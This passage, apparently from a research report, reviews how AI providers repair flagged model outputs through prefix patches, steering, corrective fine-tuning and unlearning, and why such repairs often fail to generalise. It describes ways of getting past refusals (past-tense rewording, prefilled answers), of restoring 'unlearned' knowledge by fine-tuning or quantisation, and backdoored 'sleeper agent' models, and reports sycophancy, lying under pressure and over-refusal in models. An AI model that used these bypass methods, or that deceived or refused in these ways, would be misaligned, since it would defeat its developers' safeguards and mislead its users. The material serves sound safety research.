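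The prefix is most useful to companies that supply models for customers to run on their own machines. They can send customers a 4.7-megabyte file instead of a complete 13-gigabyte copy of Llama-2-7B. A provider that runs its own chat service saves much less, since it doesn't have to send the model to anyone.

The prefix's low training requirements also leave out the safer reference model. Training that model for Llama-2-7B took about 96 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours) and 24,576 pairs of answers, whereas the prefix needed 1.7 GPU-hours and 1,079 examples. Arif and colleagues present this as a 56-fold reduction in computing, but the safer model must be trained before the prefix can imitate it. The safer model can come from another family, since prefixes for the two Llama models worked about as well or better when they were trained to imitate Aya-23.

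A safer model may not exist for a new failure. Other chatbots may lack information about the councillor or repeat the same accusation. The provider would then have to write the preferred answers itself, or put the facts of the case in a model's prompt and have the model generate the answers.

A provider will also have more than one failure to correct, so Arif and colleagues tried to combine a patch for toxicity with one for gender bias in Llama-2-7B. When they averaged the numbers in the two prefixes, every toxicity prompt again produced toxic text. When they kept the toxicity prefix and trained a second prefix to go with it, 83% did. Training a single prefix first on toxicity and then on bias gave the best result, but the share of prompts that produced toxic text still rose from 43% to 58%. Mixing old toxicity examples into the second round did not lower that share.

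### Restoring lost safety with one example

Some repairs need far less data. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had lost their safety training through later fine-tuning. This can happen when a customer adapts a model to its own task, even with harmless data.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful questions and answers, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained it on a single example, a question about how to get around security checks followed by a short refusal. Ten passes over this example reduced the rate to zero. In a similar test with Llama-2-7B, the repair took one or two minutes of GPU time and hardly affected the model's skill at the task it had been fine-tuned for. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the researchers used ten for GPT-4.1, which reduced its attack success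 rate from 12.4% to zero.

Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to select the example from 256 candidates. In tests on Llama-2-7B, a broadly worded refusal cut the attack success rate from 95.2% to zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Adding more examples improved safety only slightly and made the model worse at its task.

To explain the result, the researchers examined the gradient, the list of weight changes that training on an example would make. They split it into separate directions and found that 20 of them accounted for 86–95% of its strength, depending on the model. A general refusal would change the weights in much the same way as the whole set of candidates, so training on one example could have most of the effect of training on many.

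This kind of repair differs from correcting a new failure because the original safety training had already taught these models to refuse. One example was enough to return them roughly to where they had started. Mistral-7B answered 23.6% of the harmful requests before the damaging fine-tuning and still answered 16.4% after the repair. If the model has always made the accusation about the councillor, it has no earlier good behaviour to restore. A general refusal wouldn't help either, because the question about her is legitimate.

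Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, restore lost safety without training. They compare a safe model's internal numbers for different kinds of prompts and turn the difference into a very small adapter, which engineers can attach to other models derived from the same original. Eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, and the adapter raised their scores by 8.5 points. In Qwen models, safety gains came with larger increases in over-refusal and larger losses of general ability. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the adapter withstands attackers who change their methods to get around it.

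### How long each kind of fix takes

Companies publish more about quick fixes than about retraining. The following table therefore combines documented times with estimates:

| Fix | Likely time | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New system instructions | Hours | OpenAI changed them the same night in April 2025 |
| Addition to a blocklist | Hours | An estimate; it requires no training |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | OpenAI needed around 24 hours for GPT-4o |
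| Retrained filter | Days | Anthropic plans for one to ten days |
| Corrective fine-tuning with full tests | Weeks | An estimate; small experiments show only the training time |
| New model | Months | Arif and colleagues put major releases at one or two a year |

The best-documented case is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, where most of the delay came from recognising the problem. OpenAI finished releasing that version on Friday, 25 April 2025, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

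Returning to an earlier version is quick because that version has already passed its tests. It works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same failure, so it would not help the councillor if every version had accused her. It also removes any improvements that came with the update.

OpenAI treated the return to the old version as temporary. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to core training techniques among the next steps. The company's longer account gives precise times for the new instructions and the return to the old version, but none for the retraining.

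The repair to the filters of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model is also hard to time. After someone reported a way around the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the reported behaviour, and the service now passes blocked requests to another model, Opus 4.8. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the company redeployed Fable 5 from 1 July 2026, after US export controls kept it off the market for 19 days. The length of that period depended on the government's decision, so it doesn't show how long the training took.

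The estimate of weeks for corrective fine-tuning is the least certain in the table. The published training times of minutes or hours are for small models or very small sets of examples, and they leave out much of the work involved in a public release. OpenAI released five major updates of GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, but a single urgent repair could be faster.

China's 2023 draft rule would have given providers three months, or about 13 weeks, to stop a model from generating flagged content again. The quicker fixes and a focused fine-tuning run would probably fit within that period, but training a new model often wouldn't. A provider that waited for its next regular update could also miss the deadline. If it released updates every ten weeks and received a report four weeks before one of them, too late to include a fix, the repair would come 14 weeks after the report.

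A popular service would have faced thousands of these deadlines at once, so it would also have had to combine many corrections in each update. Arif and colleagues had trouble combining just two, which suggests that interference between corrections could be a greater obstacle than the time each one takes.

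## Does a patch generalise, or does it only suppress the reported prompts?

A patch can fail by missing harmful prompts similar to the reported one, so that the model refuses the original request but answers a reworded version. It can also fail by blocking harmless prompts that share words or sentence structure with the reported one. For example, after a patch for the false accusation against the town councillor, the chatbot might still repeat the story to someone who asks in Spanish, or it might refuse to say when she was elected.

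A patch can miss harmful prompts similar to the reported ones, or it can block harmless prompts that resemble them. Either error is easy to avoid if the other doesn't matter, so a useful test needs both kinds of prompts. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built *PatchBench* to test both, because an average attack success rate and a general ability score don't measure how precise a repair is.

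### 400 real failures and their neighbours

The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections and removed duplicates, malformed prompts and requests with only weak harmful intent. They sent the remaining 15,314 to eight open models, each set to always choose the most likely token. A classifier called WildGuard picked out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A language model compared these answers in pairs to rank them by harmfulness. The researchers read each model's 200 most harmful answers and kept 50. Of these 400 failures, 38.5% concern weapons, 36.0% cyberattacks, and the rest crime, fraud and abuse.

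Every item is therefore a request that a particular model answered. A test full of prompts the model already refused would make any patch look good, because there would be nothing to repair.

For each failure, another language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts:

- 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with different punctuation, capital letters or spelling
- five harmless prompts with the same structure as the original
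- five harmless prompts that use its most harmful words, for example in a request for general information

The first score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the model refuses. A patch that blocked only the original would raise this score by five percentage points. The second score is the share of the ten harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

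Before any patch, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.2% on the harmful prompts. It had answered all the original requests, so it must have refused about a third of the variants. If a patched model refuses one variant, that is therefore weak evidence that the patch fixed the failure.

### How activation steering works

Canesse and colleagues used these prompts to test activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights. An activation is the long list of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token. Researchers can average the activations for harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average for harmful prompts that it answers. The result is a direction, r, associated with refusing. They can also find it by comparing the same prompt with a refusing ending and with a complying one.

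While the model runs, the software adds this direction to the activation h in some of the layers:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength. If it is too low, the model continues to answer harmful prompts, and if it is too high, the model refuses too much or its text deteriorates. The four methods in the test differ mainly in how they decide when to add something, and how much:

- AST adds the same amount for every prompt.
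- CAST adds it only if the activation sufficiently resembles those of known harmful prompts.
- AlphaSteer calculates the addition from the activation itself (h′ = h + λΔh), using a table of numbers Δ that researchers fit so that the addition is close to zero for harmless prompts.
- AdaSteer adds one direction that increases refusal and another that counteracts it, and calculates the strength of each for every prompt.

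A simplified example shows why even the selective methods can block harmless prompts. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and ordinary harmless prompts differ only in the first. AlphaSteer can then base its addition on the second number alone. It adds nothing to a harmless prompt at (3, 0) and the full refusal vector to a harmful one at (3, 2). But a harmless question about a dangerous subject might be at (3, 1) and get half of that vector, which may be enough to make the model refuse.

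### What steering did to the neighbouring prompts

Canesse and colleagues tested all four methods on four of the eight models. The last column gives the change in the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU:

| Model | Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | None | 40.1% | 98.6% | – |
| | AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | −4.88 |
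| | AdaSteer | 87.9% | 84.4% | −2.50 |
| | AST | 95.6% | 66.8% | −20.81 |
| | CAST | 82.5% | 82.4% | −3.44 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 32.2% | 99.2% | – |
| | AlphaSteer | 73.2% | 95.8% | −10.29 |
| | AdaSteer | 77.2% | 96.0% | −11.85 |
| | AST | 89.9% | 63.2% | −21.62 |
| | CAST | 67.5% | 91.4% | −1.16 |
| Llama 8B | None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| | AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| | AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
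| | AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| | CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| Gemma 4B | None | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| | AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.20 |
| | AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.00 |
| | AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.20 |
| | CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.52 |

Every method raised refusals of harmful prompts by at least 35 points, while blocking the exact prompt would raise them by only five. Steering clearly affected more than the original requests, but it usually also affected many harmless prompts.

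On Llama 8B, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 31.2% to 81.5% and hardly changed the MMLU score. But the share of harmless neighbouring prompts that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%, a loss of about 130 answers on 500 prompts. An engineer who checked only harmful-prompt refusals and MMLU would miss this. Harmless questions usually outnumber harmful ones in real use. If the model received 1,000 harmless and 20 harmful prompts of these kinds, CAST would make it refuse about ten more of the harmful ones and about 263 more of the harmless ones.

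AlphaSteer had the best combination of the two scores on Qwen 3B. The model refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and still answered 94.2% of the harmless ones, but it lost almost five points on MMLU. A test of neighbouring prompts and a general test can therefore each miss damage that the other finds.

The models also wrongly refused different kinds of harmless prompts. With AlphaSteer, Llama 8B mostly refused those that shared the original request's structure, while with CAST, Gemma 4B refused more of those that shared the request's harmful words. An engineer could use this to choose more harmless examples for the next attempt.

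A method's results on one model did not reliably predict its results on another. AST was the least selective method on the small models, but on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, it left 94.5% of harmless prompts answered and stopped only 62.5% of harmful ones. On that model, AlphaSteer stopped the largest share of harmful prompts (79.7%) but left the smallest share of harmless ones answered (74.8%).

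The measurements seem fairly reliable. The ranking of the methods, averaged over the four models, stayed the same when GPT-4o wrote the neighbouring prompts instead. Three people checked 202 of WildGuard's labels, and their majority vote matched 92.6% of them. WildGuard missed refusals more often than it wrongly labelled other responses as refusals, so the true number of wrongly refused harmless prompts is probably slightly higher than measured.

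PatchBench tested steering, not fine-tuning, and none of the patches came from a single report. AST used 100 harmless prompts with refusing and complying endings, while the other methods also used about 1,500 harmful prompts per model. The researchers then adjusted the steering strength on separate prompts of the same kinds as those in the final test. The results therefore show how precisely a broad safety measure acts around known failures, and a patch made from one example might well miss more variants. The test also counts refusal as the only correct response to a harmful prompt, which suits requests about weapons but not a legitimate question about the councillor.

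### Training on one kind of rewording

A model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests may still answer them when they are reworded. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) put 100 harmful requests into the past tense. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no harmful answers to the original requests, but it answered 74% of them when given up to 20 rewordings of each. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 1% to 88%, and a single rewording worked 57% of the time.

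It is hard to predict how far refusal training generalises. It usually works in other languages, yet it often failed when requests were reworded with a much smaller, grammatical change. A similar grammatical change was less effective at bypassing refusals, succeeding 25% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rewording also got more requests past the separate input filters of OpenAI's o1 models, which blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the reworded ones.

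Results from the two GPT models suggest that developers may fix a known attack without fixing the underlying weakness. An older technique, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% of the time against the later GPT-4o. According to the same judge, the grammatical change succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of the time against GPT-4o.

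The researchers then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 394 reworded versions of 50 harmful requests, paired each with a short refusal, and mixed them with ordinary conversations. They tested the result on the other 50 requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar subjects:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Reworded harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
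|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair generalised to new subjects, since none of the 50 test requests was in the training data. It is unknown whether the repair would have stopped a different kind of rewording.

All four versions used the same 394 refusals and differed only in the number of ordinary conversations, which ranged from about 19,300 in the 2% mix to about 900 in the 30% mix. With few ordinary conversations, the model learned to refuse much more often in general. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the trade-off. Their harmless test requests resembled the harmful ones in subject but lacked the same grammatical change, so the tests may have missed some of the over-refusal.

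### When training changes only the start of an answer

One possible explanation for such gaps is that safety training acts mainly on how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that standard safety training of Gemma and Llama-2 models often has most of its effect on the first few tokens. A refusal tends to open with a stock phrase, and once the model has written it, the rest of the refusal follows easily.

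The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts to comply, multiplied by the probability that it then continues:

P(harmful answer) = P(start) · P(continuation | start)

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8 before training, so the model gives the harmful answer 40% of the time. Training lowers the first to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, which reduces the rate of harmful answers to 0.8%. If a new wording raises the first probability back to 0.5, the rate returns to 40%. If training had also lowered the second probability to 0.1, the same wording would produce the harmful answer only 5% of the time.

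Later work suggests that training can suppress unsafe content further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a version that presents training examples in stages. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Models trained in stages also did better against attackers who supplied the beginning of the answer, which gets past a refusal that depends on the opening words.

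A model may also contain usable information about harm long after the point where it would normally refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless answers increasingly well as the answers grew longer, while those at ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. A patch could therefore check for harm partway through an answer, even if the model itself tends to refuse only at the start.

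### Suppression that covers many prompts

A patch can cover almost every wording and still be a form of suppression. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2, a small language model, produce less toxic text. They found that the internal features that promote toxic words were still in place after training. The model's activations had shifted so that they mostly bypassed these features, and the researchers could bring the toxic behaviour back with a simple change to the model.

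This difference may not matter to users of a chat service as long as nobody makes such a change. It matters more when a company releases the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it. Removing the content itself requires other methods, such as unlearning.

In *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment from the same year, Hubinger and colleagues showed how a repair can give false reassurance. They gave models a backdoor, a harmful behaviour set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. They searched for other prompts that produced the behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The extra training had made them better at telling the trigger apart from similar prompts, which hid the problem from anyone who didn't know the trigger.

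This result shows that training on every failure testers can find does not always remove the behaviour. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary repairs go wrong, because most failures in public models do not come from a planted backdoor.

### Repairs that worked on unseen tests

The best evidence that patches can generalise comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain small open models to reduce ten failures. These included agreeing with a user's false beliefs, answering disguised harmful requests, lying under pressure, making claims a source doesn't support, and revealing personal information.

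For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the training program. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, or sets of questions. The agent knew the benchmarks' names and what they measured but had never seen the questions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

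The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1, so c is 50%. Chen and colleagues combined the improvements on the n benchmarks using a geometric mean, the n-th root of their product. Improvements of 90%, 90% and 1% give a combined score of only 20%, although their ordinary average is about 60%. An agent therefore could not succeed by fixing one version of the failure and neglecting the others.

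For all ten failures, the method with the highest combined score also improved the model on another benchmark that no agent knew about. Chen and colleagues then applied one of the leading methods for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained. They also ran Petri, an audit in which a language model invents new situations and talks with the tested model over several turns. The retrained models did better on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length.

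These repairs were often incomplete. The best method for reducing agreement with false beliefs achieved 26.4% of the possible improvement, while the best one for reducing lying under pressure achieved 82%. The held-out tests were deliberately related to the original ones, and for some failures, such as power seeking, they were a separate part of the same benchmark.

Better benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour in the Petri audit. The original model scored 7.5 for lying under pressure, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. The method chosen as the best reduced this to 5.7, but a method from the middle of the ranking reduced it to 5.4. One of the weakest methods raised it to 8.1, even though its benchmark score had improved slightly.

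The training also made all ten retrained models worse at following precise instructions, and for five failures their instruction-following scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers had excluded methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

A version of the study on Anthropic's website is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's narrower wording, "well-characterized", fits the evidence better, since agents can only search for a repair once someone has found a way to measure the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, where results are hard to check, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. This could apply to repairs for a flagged output that is new and hard to describe.

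### Starting from one reported example

Providers usually have a report of a bad answer rather than a set of benchmarks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example. The agent proposes why the prompt led to a bad answer, then varies this hypothesis by changing the subject or structure of the prompt, with at most two changes at a time. For each hypothesis, a program writes 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless counterparts.

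After ten rounds, the agent has 50 to 60 hypotheses and more than 1,000 prompts of each kind. It sets aside about a tenth of the hypotheses for the final test, preferably those that differ most from the rest. The test therefore includes new types of prompts as well as new wordings. The agent then fine-tunes the model with a low-rank adapter and repeatedly adjusts the mix of harmful, harmless and ordinary examples.

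For a version of Qwen-2.5 that agreed too readily with users, the failure rate on the test hypotheses fell to 5.3%. In the harmless cases, where the user was right to correct it, the model wrongly held its ground only 1.1% of the time. But on an independent benchmark for the same failure, the rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a test built by the same agent as the training data can be too easy, even when it covers separate hypotheses.

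The repair worked much less well on Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut the failure rate by just over two percentage points. This model lost other skills easily, so the agent used 85% of the training data to preserve them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the settings that had worked for Qwen, Llama's score on a harder version of MMLU fell from 46% to 12%. They recommend adding the safety examples to the developer's main training data instead of correcting a finished model. That might work better, but a provider would probably have to wait longer for the repair.

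### What makes a patch generalise

Variety in the examples seems to matter most. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting their agents work with only one benchmark for prompt injection. The best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. On two others for the same failure, one result improved by 2.0% and the other worsened, scoring −11.9%. The researchers repeated the experiment with disguised harmful requests, using three teams of eight agents, each with a different benchmark. The winning methods again brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks their team had not used.

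This agrees with what happened when developers trained a filter on generated variants of an attack, but the number of examples alone is not a good measure of variety. A thousand prompts from one template may teach a model only to recognise that template. The examples should differ in the features that a new user might change, such as the language, the form of the question and the length of the conversation.

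How broadly engineers define the failure also matters, because failures that look alike may have different causes. Chen and colleagues treated lying under pressure and lying on a user's instructions as separate mechanisms, and did not expect a repair for one to work for the other. Engineers who define the failure by a few reported sentences may train against only one of its causes. If they target "harmful answers" in general, they will have trouble finding enough varied examples and will put many more harmless prompts at risk.

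Including contrasting harmless examples in the training limits how far a repair spreads. The best method against lying under pressure used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting every user. A simpler repair would train the model to ignore any manipulative text after a question and give its usual answer, but the model might then also ignore harmless instructions, such as a request to answer in a certain format.

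In a longer experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten kinds of failure at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best version that passed the check for over-refusal scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 would mean a complete repair. Another version scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. Keeping the model helpful was harder than stopping one repair from making another failure worse.

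The training method can make a difference even when the engineers have free choice of examples. When the agents could only use supervised fine-tuning with examples of their own design, their best repair for agreement with false beliefs achieved 4.5% of the possible improvement. This rose to 18.7% when they could also use a frozen copy of the model as a reference. In a typical version, the copy sees a plain question, and the model in training sees the same question with a user's false belief added. Training then reduces the difference between their probabilities for the next token:

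D = Σᵥ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here v runs over all possible tokens, p is the copy's probability and q is the trained model's. If the copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, while the trained model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, D is about 0.79. D is zero when the added belief no longer changes the probabilities. This comparison used one run per method and no held-out test, so it shows which repairs fitted the known benchmarks better but not which ones would generalise further.

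Besides reworded questions, the training set for the councillor's case should include prompts in several languages, requests for biographies and stories, and conversations in which a user insists that she went to prison. Its contrasting prompts should be closely matched, such as a court record of a conviction and the same record with an acquittal. The engineers should take the test prompts from a different source, such as real conversations or testers who haven't seen the training data. None of these experiments tested a repair for a single false claim about one person, so the number of examples this would take is unknown.

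## Can the content be removed from the model instead of suppressed?

Most patches only suppress a flagged output. Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain material. The only sure way to do this is to delete the material from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which costs too much to repeat for every complaint. Researchers have therefore tried to change the existing weights. In most tests of their methods, a little more training or simple compression of the model has brought back much of the "removed" content.

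### How to tell whether something is gone

The usual definition compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. If D is the training data, F the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning method, then

U(A(D)) should behave like A(D without F)

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the Harry Potter novels in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They had models continue passages from the books and scored how closely the wording matched the real text, from 0 to 100. The model trained on the novels scored 99.8. A model retrained without them still scored 14.3, because it had seen articles from a fan website and any two English stories share some wording. A score of 0 after unlearning is therefore lower than real removal would produce, and the model is probably avoiding ordinary phrases as well.

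Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a stricter definition that concerns the weights themselves. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. After complete removal, nobody should be able to work out from the weights whether the model had learned 1948 or 1949. In mathematical terms,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

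where θ stands for the original weights and Y for the correct answer. I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that merely refuses to discuss the organisation fails this test, because the year is still in its weights.

### Training a model to forget

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and makes the text to be forgotten less likely. On its own, it destroys the model, since nothing limits how unlikely the text can become. In the Harry Potter test, it reduced copying to zero, but the model's score on questions about the fan articles, which it was supposed to retain, also fell to zero. Engineers therefore add a penalty for losing other abilities:

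L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is the loss on the unwanted text, and L_retain is the loss on text the model should still handle well. Training lowers L, which raises L_forget and keeps L_retain low. A larger α protects the model's other abilities better but weakens the forgetting.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the damage in another way. It is direct preference optimisation without the preferred answer:

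L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])

Here y is the unwanted text, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. Training pushes the weights less as the text becomes less likely. With β set to 0.1, the push falls to about 2% of its original strength once a passage is 10²⁰ times less likely than it was. A 100-token passage reaches that point when each token is only about 37% less likely.

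Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal numbers instead of its words. At a chosen layer, it trains the model to lower

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

where h is the model's activation, h₀ that of a frozen copy, u a random direction and c a number that sets the strength. When the model reads a text about dangerous viruses, the first term pushes its activation towards the random direction, so the later layers receive something close to noise. The second term keeps activations for other texts as they were.

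### Recovering one fact by training on others

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning methods remove facts from a model or hide them. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and divided them into five groups of 157 questions. After applying an unlearning method to all five groups, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning had erased the facts in the fifth group, retraining on the other four groups could not have restored them.

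The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's, with both measured after the same extra training. The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain penalty, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. For historical years, general academic knowledge and questions about dangerous subjects, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

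The rate can't fall to zero, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 80%, complete removal would leave a rate of about 31% (25/80). A rate of 88% therefore means the methods removed very little.

The result was different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate fell below 35%, probably close to guessing, but after RMU it stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. They studied only one set of fine-tuned facts. But if they are right, experiments that first teach a model the material, as the 2024 copyright takedown benchmark did with news articles, overstate how well unlearning works on text from the original training.

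The researchers checked that their test could find hidden knowledge by building a model they knew contained it. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and training on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that content remains. But the test could still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model, so a low rate doesn't prove the content is gone.

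### What happens when the weights are rounded

Zhang and colleagues brought content back without any training. Companies and users often store a model's weights with fewer digits, a form of compression called quantisation, to save memory. With N bits per weight, the software rounds each weight w to

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning has changed another weight from 0.23 to 0.21. With 4 bits, the step Δ is 0.1 and both values become 0.2, so the rounding undoes the change. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, and the two values remain different.

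Unlearning is vulnerable to this because engineers use very small weight changes to protect the model's other abilities. The following table shows the copying scores for the Harry Potter novels:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
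| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on retained text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, kept close to the original on retained text | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

With methods that protected other abilities, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

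Zhang and colleagues then tried larger weight changes, limited to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. With NPO, the copying score now stayed at zero even when the model was compressed to 4 bits, but the score for knowledge of the retained articles fell from 57.0 to 46.1. The same approach combined with one form of gradient ascent lowered a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2. The results also depended heavily on the settings. A provider that compresses a model after unlearning therefore needs to repeat its tests on the compressed version.

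### Have newer methods done better?

Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms that the earlier methods are fragile. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities that RMU had suppressed. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearning reduced a small Llama model's accuracy on the targeted facts to 0%. Later training on harmful data raised it above 60% in the worst case, and with most of the unlearning methods, even harmless training brought the facts back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this effect of harmless training mainly to syntax, because text on a different subject can still bring back forgotten text if its sentences have a similar structure.

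Several new methods aim to withstand further training. One approach prepares the model for it during unlearning:

min over θ of [ max over small δ of L_forget(θ + δ) + α · L_retain(θ) ]

In this formula, L_forget is high when the model still retains the material, and δ is the small weight change that would restore the most of it. The engineers look for weights θ where even this change restores little. According to the survey, NPO trained this way was about as robust as an earlier safeguard that required much more computation.

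*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) uses a projection, which discards part of the information in the model's activations. After five rounds of retraining on similar material, accuracy on the forgotten questions stayed below 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing. With most other methods, accuracy rose to around 50%.

Two more papers report good results on Deeb and Roger's test. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) estimates which blocks of layers hold the most harmful knowledge and concentrates the unlearning there. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that less knowledge returned than with earlier methods that caused as much forgetting.

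All of these results come from the methods' own developers, and a more determined tester may recover more of the removed content. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026) tested a number of well-known unlearning methods on knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. Retraining defeated every one when the testers tried enough different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The study predates the newest of these methods, so it doesn't settle how well they work.

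Retraining on the unlearned subject itself is a harsher test than Deeb and Roger's, because it can teach the material anew, as it eventually would to a model that had never seen it. A fair test checks whether the unlearned model relearns the material faster than such a model learns it.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) also compares relearning speed with that of a model trained on filtered data, but for a method closer to starting again. The researchers first suppress an ability in one model, then train a new model with random starting weights to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. The new model never receives the old weights, so knowledge that the first model no longer shows is unlikely to carry over. As the title indicates, distillation makes unlearning more robust, but in these experiments the new model needed as many training steps as the original, so using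 the method on a large commercial model would amount to training a replacement.

### Books that fine-tuning brought back

Companies mostly use refusal training and filters to keep copyrighted books out of their models' answers. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) examined what remains in the models despite these safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

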